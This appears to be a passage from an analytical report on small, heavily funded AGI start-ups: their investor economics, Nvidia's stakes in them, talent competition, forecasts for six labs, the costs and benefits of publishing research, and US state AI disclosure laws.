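Here *p* is the chance that the lab joins the frontier, *s* the share the investor still owns by then, *W* the lab's worth, *q* the chance of a modest sale instead, and *R* what the investor gets back from that sale. As an invented example, suppose a fund pays $1 billion for 20 percent of a lab, and later rounds reduce that to 10 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance that the lab becomes worth $300 billion and a 35 percent chance of a sale that returns the fund's $1 billion, the stake has an expected value of $1.85 billion. Over ten years that is a return of only about 6 percent a year, which is poor for so much risk. If the chance of reaching $300 billion is 10 percent, the return rises to nearly 13 percent a year. At such prices an investor needs to be fairly optimistic that the lab will join the frontier, because a modest sale adds little to the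 expected value.

The sale matters more as protection against losses. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and staff get anything. If the fund in this example were the only investor, a $1 billion sale would repay it in full, even though the lab had lost four fifths of its value. Likomanova wrote in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze* that a growing number of investors see elite researchers as an asset class, since a larger company will probably want the team even if the team's research fails.

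Not every investor accepts this. *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors* (Low, 2026), which reposts a *Wall Street Journal* article by Kate Clark, reports a prediction by Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital that the vast majority of neolabs would end up with something only slightly better than what exists, which he considered worthless. Dave Munichiello, whose firm GV backed Flapping Airplanes, wanted to know whether founders would stay for ten years or had "four houses that they need to pay" for.

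Radical Ventures describes three possible outcomes for a neolab. In its optimistic case, the lab follows Anthropic, raises tens of billions of dollars and becomes a frontier lab. In its base case, the lab loses its independence when a larger company absorbs its team and technology. In the worst case, money and confidence run out, and researchers leave for competitors offering ten times the pay. A high valuation can make this worse by deterring buyers who might have bought the lab at a lower price. The firm gives no probabilities, and it has stakes in several neolabs that would benefit if other investors considered a sale likely.

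It also reports that since the start of 2025, 13 model developers in North America and Europe, apart from the frontier labs, have raised at least $1 billion in one round, and eight of them were neolabs. Sequoia and Lightspeed are among the most active venture firms, but Nvidia has made more of these investments than any of them. More than 40 neolab founders came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined.

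In January 2026 TechCrunch proposed a five-level scale for how hard an AI lab is trying to make money, regardless of whether it succeeds. Labs at level 5 already make millions of dollars a day. Those at level 4 have a detailed plan to get rich, those at level 3 have promising but undisclosed product ideas, and those at level 2 have only the outline of a plan. Labs at level 1 are not focused on making money. TechCrunch put SSI, the lab with the most money per employee, at level 1. Rojas repeated a source's claim that Thinking Machines has since reached annual revenue of more than $100 million. That is about $274,000 a day, well short of level 5. The scale helps separate labs that investors tend to discuss together, but intentions change quickly. Sutskever was already unsure in 2025 whether SSI would keep to its original plan.

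### Why Nvidia funds its own customers

Nvidia has more to gain from a neolab than a venture firm does. It gets shares, a buyer for its chips, and sometimes some influence over what the next generation of AI will need from those chips. It also has reason to want many customers, because Google makes its own AI chips and supplies them to others. 余 described the SSI investment, which moved a leading lab from Google's chips to Nvidia's, as part of a pattern of Nvidia tying labs to itself with money and computing power. Thinking Machines was an earlier example.

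As with SSI, critics object that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. If it invests an amount *I*, the lab spends a fraction *f* of that on Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia keeps a fraction *m* of the price as profit, the investment really costs Nvidia:

*I × (1 − f × m)*

With *m* at 70 percent, Nvidia pays 30 cents for each dollar's worth of shares if all the money returns to it, and 65 cents if only half does. Because of this discount, Nvidia can accept a higher valuation than other investors would, so its participation is weaker evidence of a lab's worth than it looks.

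However, the discount exists only if Nvidia could not have sold those chips to somebody else. In a shortage, another customer would have paid cash for them, so Nvidia gives up that sale by supplying the lab. Chips were scarce in 2026. Likomanova's newsletter cited a report that the rental price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had risen 48 percent in two months. The objection will be much stronger if the shortage ends. Labs that could no longer raise money would stop buying chips just when Nvidia needed customers, and Nvidia's shares in those labs would lose value at the same time. Cloud companies that had built data centres for the labs would suffer too.

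### Pay, poaching and who stays

Public data on salaries comes mostly from American visa applications, which leave out bonuses and shares. *This New AI Startup Led By a Former OpenAI Exec* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in early 2025 Thinking Machines paid three technical employees $450,000 each and a fourth $500,000. OpenAI's average for 29 employees was $292,115, and Anthropic's for 14 was $387,500. SSI's only application in 2026 listed a salary of $500,000, according to *Safe Superintelligence Inc*.

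The later pay figures for Thinking Machines are hard to reconcile. Ellis' *Thinking Machines Lab Inc. H1B Salaries* gives a median of $194,834 for 37 technical positions in 2026, but a16z's *Careers at Thinking Machines Lab* advertised an engineering job at $350,000 to $475,000. H-1B applications also have to state the legal minimum pay for the occupation, so the median may partly reflect those minimums rather than actual pay.

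A neolab can match or beat the largest labs on salary, but it falls behind on bonuses and on shares that employees can soon sell. Clark reported that large technology companies were offering more than $300 million to individual experts. Meta also bought into businesses to get the people who ran them. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI to attract Alexandr Wang and his colleagues, and agreed to acquire NFDG before hiring its founders, Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. NFDG was an investor in SSI, which Gross was leaving.

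Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that researchers considering a move care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach, as well as money. Some want to earn as much as they can before AI takes over more of their work. Lilian Weng, who left Thinking Machines in July 2026, said that being a co-founder had affected her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI.

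SignalFire (2025), a venture firm, used LinkedIn profiles to find what share of recruits at larger labs were still with the same employer after two years. The share was 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta as a whole. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. No comparable retention figures exist for neolabs, most of which are too young.

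Newer figures come from the British company Zeki Data, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

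These ratios mix retention with growth, since a company that hires quickly gets a high ratio even if many people leave. For a company that grows by a fraction *g* in a year and hires *r* people for each one who leaves, the number of leavers as a share of the staff it started with is:

*g / (r − 1)*

Zeki puts annual staff growth at about 152 percent for Anthropic and 97 percent for OpenAI, which implies staff losses of about 7 percent and 21 percent, respectively. These loss estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025, but they are consistent with SignalFire's finding that Anthropic keeps staff better than OpenAI.

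Current and former employees told Nolan that DeepMind's turn towards products had made it less attractive to researchers. Neolabs can offer researchers more freedom, but 60 percent of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Start-ups, universities and all other employers shared the remaining 40 percent.

Flapping Airplanes avoids competing for famous researchers by hiring people who are not yet well known. Its co-founder Ben Spector took leave from a doctorate at Stanford, and in January 2026 its 11 employees included an 18-year-old still in high school. A Sequoia partner who invested said he was interested in "today's 22-year-old" who would spend ten years looking for AGI. Such recruits cost less, but investors have a shorter record to judge them by.

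Competition for staff also affects universities. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor who started his own neolab, said turnover was the highest he had seen in a decade of teaching and that it might become harder to train the next generation. The Information reported that Naomi Saphra, who was about to start a laboratory at Boston University, had to consider whether doctoral applicants would stay or leave for a company. Even so, Fortune (2025) reported that applications to AI doctoral programmes were rising and that Johns Hopkins University planned to enrol 750 doctoral students in a $2 billion expansion.

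### Buying the team without buying the company

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside, a lab that builds coding models, $6 billion to license its model-building software and hire 109 of its staff. According to *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026), a letter about the deal denied that it was an acquisition. The price works out at about $55 million per recruit, though part of it was for the software. The deal came two months after Radical Ventures named Poolside as an example of a lab that larger competitors had overtaken.

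After such an acquihire the old company continues to exist, usually with its own debts and customers, and decides how to divide the licence fee. In August 2024, for example, Google paid the chatbot company Character.AI about $2.7 billion for a licence, according to press reports, and hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, with about 30 of its roughly 130 staff. Character.AI used most of the money to buy out its shareholders at about two and a half times the price of its last funding round. Shazeer, who owned a large part of the company, reportedly received at least $750 million. The roughly 100 remaining staff kept their jobs. The company still had cash but had lost its founders, and it soon stopped trying to build the largest models.

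Character.AI's investors did well from its licensing deal, but Radical Ventures warned that some such deals limit what investors receive or leave them out, and that regulators are paying more attention to these deals. The buyer may also lose the people it hired. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal.

Ordinary purchases continue too. Hornstein's *Oura, World Labs Show Divergence in VC Exits* reports that AMD agreed in 2026 to buy World Labs, a two-year-old company that builds world models, for $8.2 billion in shares. AMD is a chip maker, as is Poolside's buyer. In November 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* suggested that large companies would buy promising start-ups and bring their former employees' ideas back in-house.

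### Forecasts for six labs

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, asked the same four questions about six of the richest neolabs. It counted a model as "frontier" if it ranked in the top five on a recognised index. If a lab releases nothing, credible reporting and independent experts would have to establish that its model is that good. Each forecast gives a median, with the true answer judged equally likely to fall above or below it, and a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

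| Lab | First frontier model | Total raised by end of 2028 | Computing power, end of 2028 | Former senior staff of the big three labs, August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) | $12.5 billion ($8–34 billion) | 0.29 gigawatts (0.06–1.09) | 3 (2–7) |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) | $7.6 billion ($3–18 billion) | 0.12 (0.01–0.6) | 14 (2–31) |
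| Thinking Machines | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) | $8.8 billion ($2–25 billion) | 0.9 (0.15–1.8) | 6 (3–12) |
| Ineffable | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) | $4.5 billion ($1.1–15 billion) | 0.16 (0.025–0.75) | 7 (4–14) |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) | $6.5 billion ($0.8–30 billion) | 0.21 (0.01–1.15) | 12 (6–26) |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) | $2.6 billion ($1–9 billion) | 0.028 (0.003–0.21) | 2 (0–5) |

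The forecasters lowered their funding estimates to allow for early takeovers and for investors who provide computing power instead of cash. FutureSearch put the 25th percentile for Ineffable at $1.15 billion, which implies about a one-in-four chance that the lab would raise almost nothing more by the end of 2028. The Discovery Loop forecast predates the company's $1.2 billion seed round, which already exceeds the bottom of the forecast range.

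The ranges are so wide that the labs' ranking means little. The definition also suits some labs better than others. FutureSearch acknowledged that AMI's success would barely show up on an index for language models. AMI could become very valuable to robot makers without producing a frontier model by that definition.

### A bet against superintelligence?

FutureSearch concluded from these forecasts that investors in neolabs are betting against superintelligence. If AI soon speeds up AI research, OpenAI and Anthropic will pull further ahead, because they have the best models and the most computing power. Even the largest median forecast in the table, 0.9 gigawatts, is less than a tenth of what OpenAI plans. A neolab would therefore have time to catch up only if progress with today's methods slowed down. FutureSearch helped to write the timelines behind the scenario *AI 2027*, so it is publicly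 committed to the view that progress will be fast.

Its own forecasts leave more room than its conclusion suggests. Five of the six labs have at least a 10 percent chance of a frontier model by August 2029. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded by then would be at least:

*1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent*

The true figure on these forecasts may be lower because the six companies' chances of success are not independent. The same chip shortage or advance by OpenAI could make them all fail. But Nvidia has invested in at least five of the six, so it does not need to know which one will succeed. It has also invested in Anthropic and can therefore profit if the established labs reach superintelligence first.

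An investor may also expect a new method to produce superintelligence soon. That is a bet against language models, or against the way the big labs train them. It fits SSI, Ineffable and AMI much better than Reflection, which uses mostly familiar methods. The bet's weakness is that a small lab would have to keep its lead after showing that its method worked, and Sutskever himself expects rivals to learn from seeing a breakthrough released.

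Investors may also back a company because its team could be sold even if it never reaches the frontier. The deals for Poolside and World Labs paid out within a few years, whereas the median dates for Ineffable, Discovery Loop and AMI are ten or more years away, longer than many venture funds last. But this reason for investing partly supports FutureSearch's view. If AI replaced human researchers very soon, the team would lose much of its resale value, so an investor who relies on a sale is betting that researchers will stay scarce for at least a few more years.

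The claim fits Mirendil, Recursive and Discovery Loop least well, because their backers are funding automated research directly. These backers are hardly betting against automated research, though they may be wrong to think that a small lab will gain more from it than OpenAI will. FutureSearch wrote that neolabs are usually explained by their distinctive approaches, but that this did not really explain Discovery Loop. Its forecasters expected the company mainly to use other labs' frontier models. If so, Discovery Loop could benefit from rapid progress at OpenAI or Anthropic, as long as they kept selling it access.

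## What publishing gains and costs a small company

A small AGI company can rarely get as much computing power as it wants, but it can choose what to publish. SSI and Thinking Machines, both led by former senior OpenAI employees, have made opposite choices.

### When publishing pays

Companies that publish find it easier to hire, because researchers want to build a reputation. Their managers can compare the work with outside standards, and the company gains prestige, as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). The cost is that rivals learn something sooner than they otherwise would. Publishing a result pays if:

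*H + F + R > v × (d − c)*

Here *H* is what the company saves on hiring, *F* is the value of feedback from outsiders, and *R* is the value of a better reputation with investors and customers. Rivals would need *d* months to find the result themselves and *c* months to copy it once it is public. Each month of lead is worth *v* to the company.

Suppose a hypothetical lab has 40 researchers who cost $500,000 a year each, and one important result it could publish. If the researchers accept 10 percent less pay to be allowed to publish, the lab saves $2 million a year. If outsiders' comments also save $1 million in wasted computing, and the attention is worth $1 million when the lab next raises money, the gains total $4 million. If rivals would need nine months to find the result on their own but three to copy it from a paper, publishing shortens the lab's lead by six months. The lab should publish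 if each month of lead is worth $500,000, since it would lose $3 million, but not if each month is worth $2 million, since it would lose $12 million.

The company could also delay publication. Each month it waits shortens the lead it gives away by a month, so at the higher price of $2 million a month, a five-month delay cuts the cost from $12 million to $2 million. Publishing is then worth the cost, as long as the researchers accept the delay and the result still impresses investors.

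The numbers depend on what the company releases. Releasing code and weights brings *c* close to zero. Thinking Machines' fix for inconsistent answers probably had a low *v*, because it improved software that all labs use. A better way to train the strongest models has a high *v*, especially if a rival can apply it with far more computers, a risk Karpathy warned OpenAI about in 2018. Reputation matters most when a company hasn't yet built one. The Atari paper gave outsiders their first good reason to take DeepMind seriously, whereas Sutskever could raise money for SSI because of his earlier work.

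A company can also give a result away and profit from something else that the result makes more valuable. In Bostrom's example, a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore gains from its own deposits even if competitors copy the technique. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), where "GPT" means general-purpose technology, applies similar reasoning to AI models. A developer loses less to rivals if the model has many uses and the developer can specialise in some of them. Thinking Machines gives away model weights and rents out the systems for adapting them. The plan's weakness is that the weights' licence lets any cloud company offer the same models, perhaps more cheaply.

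### Whether researchers accept less pay to publish

The best evidence on *H* comes from biology. The economist Scott Stern studied job offers to biologists finishing postdoctoral research, comparing employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research with employers that did not. Either kind could plausibly have paid more. Scientists who enjoy such work might accept less money for it, but a firm that takes part in science may hear of useful discoveries earlier and could share the extra profit with its staff.

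A simple comparison of salaries would be misleading, because the firms that allow publication may also attract the ablest people. Suppose a strong researcher has two offers, $110,000 with the right to publish and $120,000 without, and a weaker one has a single offer of $80,000 without. The average offer is higher with publishing ($110,000) than without ($100,000), even though the strong researcher, the only one with a choice, would have to give up $10,000 to publish.

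Stern therefore used biologists with several offers and compared the offers each person received:

*log of salary offered = a + b × science*

The term *a* differs for each researcher and captures whatever makes that person valuable to every employer. The number *b* is the difference in pay associated with a scientific job. Stern found that *b* was negative, meaning that biologists accepted lower salaries for the chance to do science. The result held when he left out offers from universities. It disappeared without the separate term for each researcher, which suggests that differences in ability otherwise obscure it.

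The finding probably holds for AI in direction but not in size. Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason for OpenAI to share its work in 2016, and Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* recalled that technology companies had lured academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. But the scientific employers in Stern's study let researchers choose their topics as well as publish, so his result does not isolate the monetary value of publishing. SSI may offer some freedom over topics without the right to publish. Only one SSI salary is on public record, and it excludes shares, so it cannot show whether secrecy makes the company pay more.

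Bostrom expected the most capable young researchers to want most to show off their skill, since they have the most to gain. If so, secrecy should hurt a lab like Flapping Airplanes, which looks for unknown researchers, more than a lab that hires people who are already famous.

### When rivals use the research

*Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) followed 3,807 publicly traded American manufacturing firms between 1980 and 2015, which published about 800,000 scientific papers. When a firm's own patent cited one of its papers, the study took that as a sign that the firm had used the research. When a competitor's patent cited the paper, the study counted a knowledge spillover, meaning that the competitor benefited from research it had not paid for. Citations from firms that sold similar products were given more weight.

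Firms were worth more on the stock market when they used their own research, and less when rivals used it. Firms later published about 5 percent fewer papers when rivals cited their research twice as often, and about 5 percent more when their own patents did.

These estimates might be too small, because a promising field attracts both more papers and more rivals. Arora and colleagues therefore also used differences in tax credits between American states, which lead rivals to do more research and file more patents for reasons unrelated to the quality of the firm's own work. With this method, they estimated that papers fell by about 10 percent and that roughly two extra citations from a firm's own patents offset three from rivals. The economists still did not claim to have proved cause and effect.

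Apple and Microsoft profited from many ideas developed at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, but Xerox earned its money back for a time from the centre's laser printer, which was close to its main business. Since then, companies have benefited less from their own research relative to their rivals. In 1990 a company's research was as likely to be cited in its own patents as in a rival's, but by 2015 it was twice as likely to be cited in a rival's, according to the American Economic Association.

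Most small AGI companies are worse off than these manufacturers. A lab without a product cannot yet use its research to sell anything, while OpenAI or Google can apply a published idea at once. Patents also help them less. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas told 许 (2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*) that drug companies can publish a finding and protect it with a patent, but AI companies often gain little by disclosing technical progress. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cited Google's 2017 transformer paper as a warning. Google patented parts of the design, but nobody pays it to use them.

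The study counted papers, so it cannot distinguish a company that did less research from one that did as much but published less. AI labs are more likely to respond by publishing less of their research than by doing less of it, because they need research to build better models.

### Short-term gains and long-term risks

The costs of publishing discussed so far fall only on the company. Bostrom asked whether openness in AI development was good for the world, and his answer depended on the time frame.

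He thought almost any form of openness was desirable in the short term, because more people could use existing methods at little cost. The effect was less clear over a somewhat longer period. A rule forcing every developer to be open could reduce the profits that pay for research, though it would also save rivals from duplicating each other's work. A single developer that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress a little, and he expected faster progress to do more good than harm for some time.

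Bostrom's main worry about publishing concerned the last stage before superintelligence. If every lab has the same algorithms, the leading labs will be close together. If the leader needs six more months to make its system safe but is only one month ahead, taking that time would let a less careful lab finish first. It could also lose its lead by adopting a safety measure that makes its system slower. Bostrom also saw two benefits. A closer race makes it less likely that a small group will capture the gains from AI, and outsiders may notice dangers that a lab has missed. He thought developers could fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability, since ability is easier to test.

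His conclusions therefore differed by what a lab discloses.

| What the lab is open about | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Good in the short term; may later make the race dangerously close |
| Methods for making AI safe | Good, if they reveal little else |
| What its systems can do, and when it expects more | Mixed: helps society prepare, but may intensify the race |
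| Goals and who controls the lab | Generally good, because it builds trust |

A lab might gain the early benefits of openness and avoid the later risks by starting open and closing at the right time. Results it published long before the final stage would have spread by then anyway. But Bostrom pointed out that a lab free to close whenever it likes has not really committed to sharing the benefits of AI. OpenAI roughly followed this path, and its critics made a similar complaint.

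He also argued that secrecy hurts small labs more than large ones, because in a closed world each lab has to make every discovery itself. Suppose superintelligence needs three discoveries, and that in a given period a large lab has a 50 percent chance of making each one and a small lab has a 5 percent chance. The large lab's chance of making all three is 12.5 percent and the small lab's is 0.0125 percent, a thousand times less. If others have published two of the three, the small lab's disadvantage shrinks to a factor of ten. Small labs therefore have a strong interest in other labs publishing, whether or not they publish their own work. This advantage disappears if computing power is the limiting factor for everyone, because published ideas then mostly help whoever owns the most chips.

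### Why AI differs from a software flaw

Bostrom was concerned with careless developers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, considered deliberate misuse and asked whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote after the argument over GPT-2. Both sides in that argument had borrowed their ideas from computer security, where people who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker, wait for a repair, and then publish.

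That custom works for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret doesn't protect anyone for long.

Other fields lack some or all of these features. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. A design for a uranium centrifuge is a more extreme case, since it helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a shelter.

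Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI research was closer to these examples than to software. Criminals had already stolen money by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Programs that detect machine-made speech might help, but somebody would have to monitor private calls, and attackers can train their systems to escape detection. Defenders may also need the publication less than attackers do, because a company like Facebook employs many AI researchers who could have found the same result.

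Publishing a result most helps people who have the skill to use it but not to discover it. Who they are depends on what a lab releases. A new idea helps experts who had nearly reached it, code helps less skilled programmers, and model weights help people who could not afford to train the model. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, but they left out the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm.

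Their conclusion is strongest for AI that deceives people. It is weaker for AI that finds flaws in programs, because defenders can patch those flaws.

### Replies from advocates of release

The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, published it so that others could prepare defences. The team argued that attackers could build such a model anyway, that defenders need to study the attack, and that keeping methods obscure does not protect anyone. Richard Socher, then at Salesforce and later a founder of Recursive, at first criticised OpenAI for delaying the release of GPT-2, saying that such models were not dangerous. When he released his own team's model, he accepted that they were dangerous but said this was a reason for more openness, because researchers need access to guard against misuse.

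Shevlane and Dafoe had partial answers to these points. Some governments could have built a text generator unaided, but many less capable attackers could not. The Grover team itself found that if attackers discarded the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same work. They thought researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. That principle is good for writing a common rule but less helpful to a lab that must decide alone, as OpenAI found with GPT-2.

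Another reply is that secrecy has its own dangers. The AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Yann LeCun as saying that, in the short term, it is much more dangerous for a few closed systems to control what everyone reads and sees than for people to misuse open ones. Shevlane and Dafoe left this question open because their framework covered only deliberate misuse, but they accepted that openness lets outsiders see what labs are working on and hold them to account.

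Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that both published and secret research could speed up the development of models that cause serious harm.

### How much AI companies publish

The count of published papers most relevant to small AGI companies comes from John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works. In 2015 he was the first to point out publicly that the blood-testing company Theranos had no peer-reviewed research behind it. His team examined all 317 AI start-ups that had been worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. It counted papers whose first or corresponding author worked for one of the companies, a sign that the company had done much of the work.

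许's report found 2,077 qualifying papers, and more than half of the companies had none. In 2025 these companies produced about one in every thousand AI papers. The top 5 percent of companies received over 90 percent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 percent. Even OpenAI, with about 4,500 employees, had only eight people with five or more qualifying papers.

The study counts only formal papers, which are one of several ways a company can be open about its research. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face pointed out that many AI companies now announce their research in blog posts and technical reports, which the team did not track. Thinking Machines' explanation of inconsistent answers would not count, although it came with code that others soon used. Ghosh thought it mattered more whether a company released enough code, data or weights for others to check its results. The team also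 found that Chinese companies consistently published more than American ones, according to an article in *Science* quoted by the blog Roughly Daily.

Ioannidis's figures do not show whether companies are publishing less than before. Other counts suggest that they are, at least among larger ones.

| Source | What it measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) | Industry-funded share of AI papers | Under 2 percent in 2015, over 11 percent in 2020, then down by about a seventh |
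| *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) | Share of experimental papers at five AI conferences with an author from industry | Peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell notably by 2024 |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) | Public papers on generative AI | Some evidence of a broad fall from 2023 to 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind |
| Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) | AI companies' disclosure about their models | Average of 40 out of 100, well below the year before |

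A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer papers, since universities may have published more. But details of the largest models have become scarcer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, amount of data or training time for several of their biggest systems.

Semafor reported in early 2024 that the top AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could delay strategically important ones on generative AI by six months. Such a delay makes sense under the inequality above, because it preserves most of a short lead and still lets researchers publish eventually. Stricter review could explain part of the steep fall in DeepMind's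 published papers, but so could its turn towards products.

The papers that companies do publish have become better documented. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests this may be because companies now submit mainly work that no longer gives them an edge, so they can include the code and data without giving up an advantage. If so, a well-documented paper is weaker evidence of a company's openness than it seems.

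### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

The organisations differ at least as much in their reasons as in what they release.

| Organisation | What it released | Reason it gave | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodAI | Research plans and some code | Transparency and cooperation | Wanted outside help |
| Vicarious, 2013 | A video and test images, but no paper until 2017 | Papers shorten a team's planning; spammers could use the method | No plan to sell the software |
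| OpenAI, GPT-2 | Weights in four stages | Misuse | Small, as it sold no product |
| MIRI, from 2018 | A small part of its research | Danger of helping other developers; time to concentrate | None |
| Conjecture | Depends on the project | Danger of bringing AGI sooner | Secrecy also protects its products |
| EleutherAI | Data, code, weights and discussions | Anyone should be able to study large models | None of its own |
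| SSI | No research or models | "Circumstances", unexplained | Secrecy protects its lead |
| Thinking Machines | Weights, some code and short descriptions | Customers can adapt the models | Attracts users to Tinker |
| Reflection AI | Weights and a long report, but not the data | AI should not belong to a few labs | Openness is what it sells |

Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4 to protect its business or to prevent misuse. The same problem is likely to recur with the most important results, because a method that makes AI much more capable is both the most valuable to rivals and the most worrying if used carelessly. Outsiders can tell the two motives apart only when they would lead a company to act differently.

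Even at MIRI, which had no commercial motive, safety was mixed with a wish to save time.

What a company shares about safety can help show whether safety is its motive for keeping other work secret. Disclosing safety methods, as Bostrom recommended, should reduce a lab's lead only slightly. OpenAI promised more of this in its Charter, which fits a safety motive better than complete silence does. A lab could also show its work in confidence to independent safety researchers. SSI gave Nvidia, an investor and supplier, rare access to its research, but does not appear to have announced similar access for outside safety experts.

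A safety reason is more believable when acting on it goes against the company's interests. Reflection markets itself as open, so restricting its hacking tool, Laser, to approved partners undercut its marketing. Thinking Machines' case is harder to judge. While the company held back the weights of Inkling 2 Small for safety tests, customers could use the model only through Tinker, so the delay may have earned it money.

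The date of a release often doesn't show whether a company kept the result secret for commercial or safety reasons. A commercial reason lapses when rivals catch up and a safety reason lapses when the danger has passed, but the two often happen together, as they did with Vicarious's CAPTCHA method and the full GPT-2. Once a competitor has made a result public, keeping it secret no longer protects the company's lead or the public.

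The reasons companies give for openness also deserve suspicion. Reflection may sincerely fear that a few labs will control AI, but it would have to make much the same argument to win customers even if it didn't. EleutherAI had no such commercial interest in openness, although the cloud companies that lent it computers did. Ineffable and Discovery Loop do not appear to have explained why they have published no research, but both are young and may not have finished anything worth publishing.

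## What the law makes a small AI company disclose

Small AGI companies still decide most of what they publish. But since 2025, three American states have passed laws that make some AI developers disclose information, and the European Union's AI Act covers many more developers. A lab like SSI, with billions of dollars but no revenue and no released model, has almost none of these duties. The state laws put their heaviest duties on companies with high revenue, and the European duties mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the market.

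### A test of computing and a test of revenue

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest law of its kind in the country. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three use the same two tests, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives in full.

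A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Money from investors is not revenue, so raising $5 billion brings a lab no closer to the $500 million threshold. Interest might count, because the laws do not define gross revenue, but at 4 percent a year a lab would need $12.5 billion in deposits to earn that much. Revenue from a lab's affiliates also counts. Affiliates are companies that control the lab, that the lab controls, or that have the same controlling owner. Nvidia's stake in SSI is probably too small to make them affiliates. If Nvidia bought Reflection outright, however, Nvidia's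 revenue would count, and Reflection would be a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a big enough model.

A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of which models pass the computing test:

*operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens*

Training Thinking Machines' Inkling took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the threshold. The first stage of training for Reflection's Beam used about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Its reinforcement learning used more processors for about as long, but the total was probably below 10²⁵. Neither model seems to have made its developer a frontier developer.

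A bigger model could soon reach 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $210 million. Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month, so about six weeks' rent would buy that much computing.

### Duties for every frontier developer, and for large ones

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow California's text closely but differ on deadlines, registration and audits.

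| Duty | Who has it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on each frontier model it deploys | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Every frontier developer | Yes | Not in the act | Yes |
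| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large only | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large only | About every three months | About every three months | About every three months |
| Register and name its main owners | Large only | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Hire an independent auditor | Large only | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine per violation | Large only | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

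Illinois was the third state to pass such a law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the first to require an independent audit.

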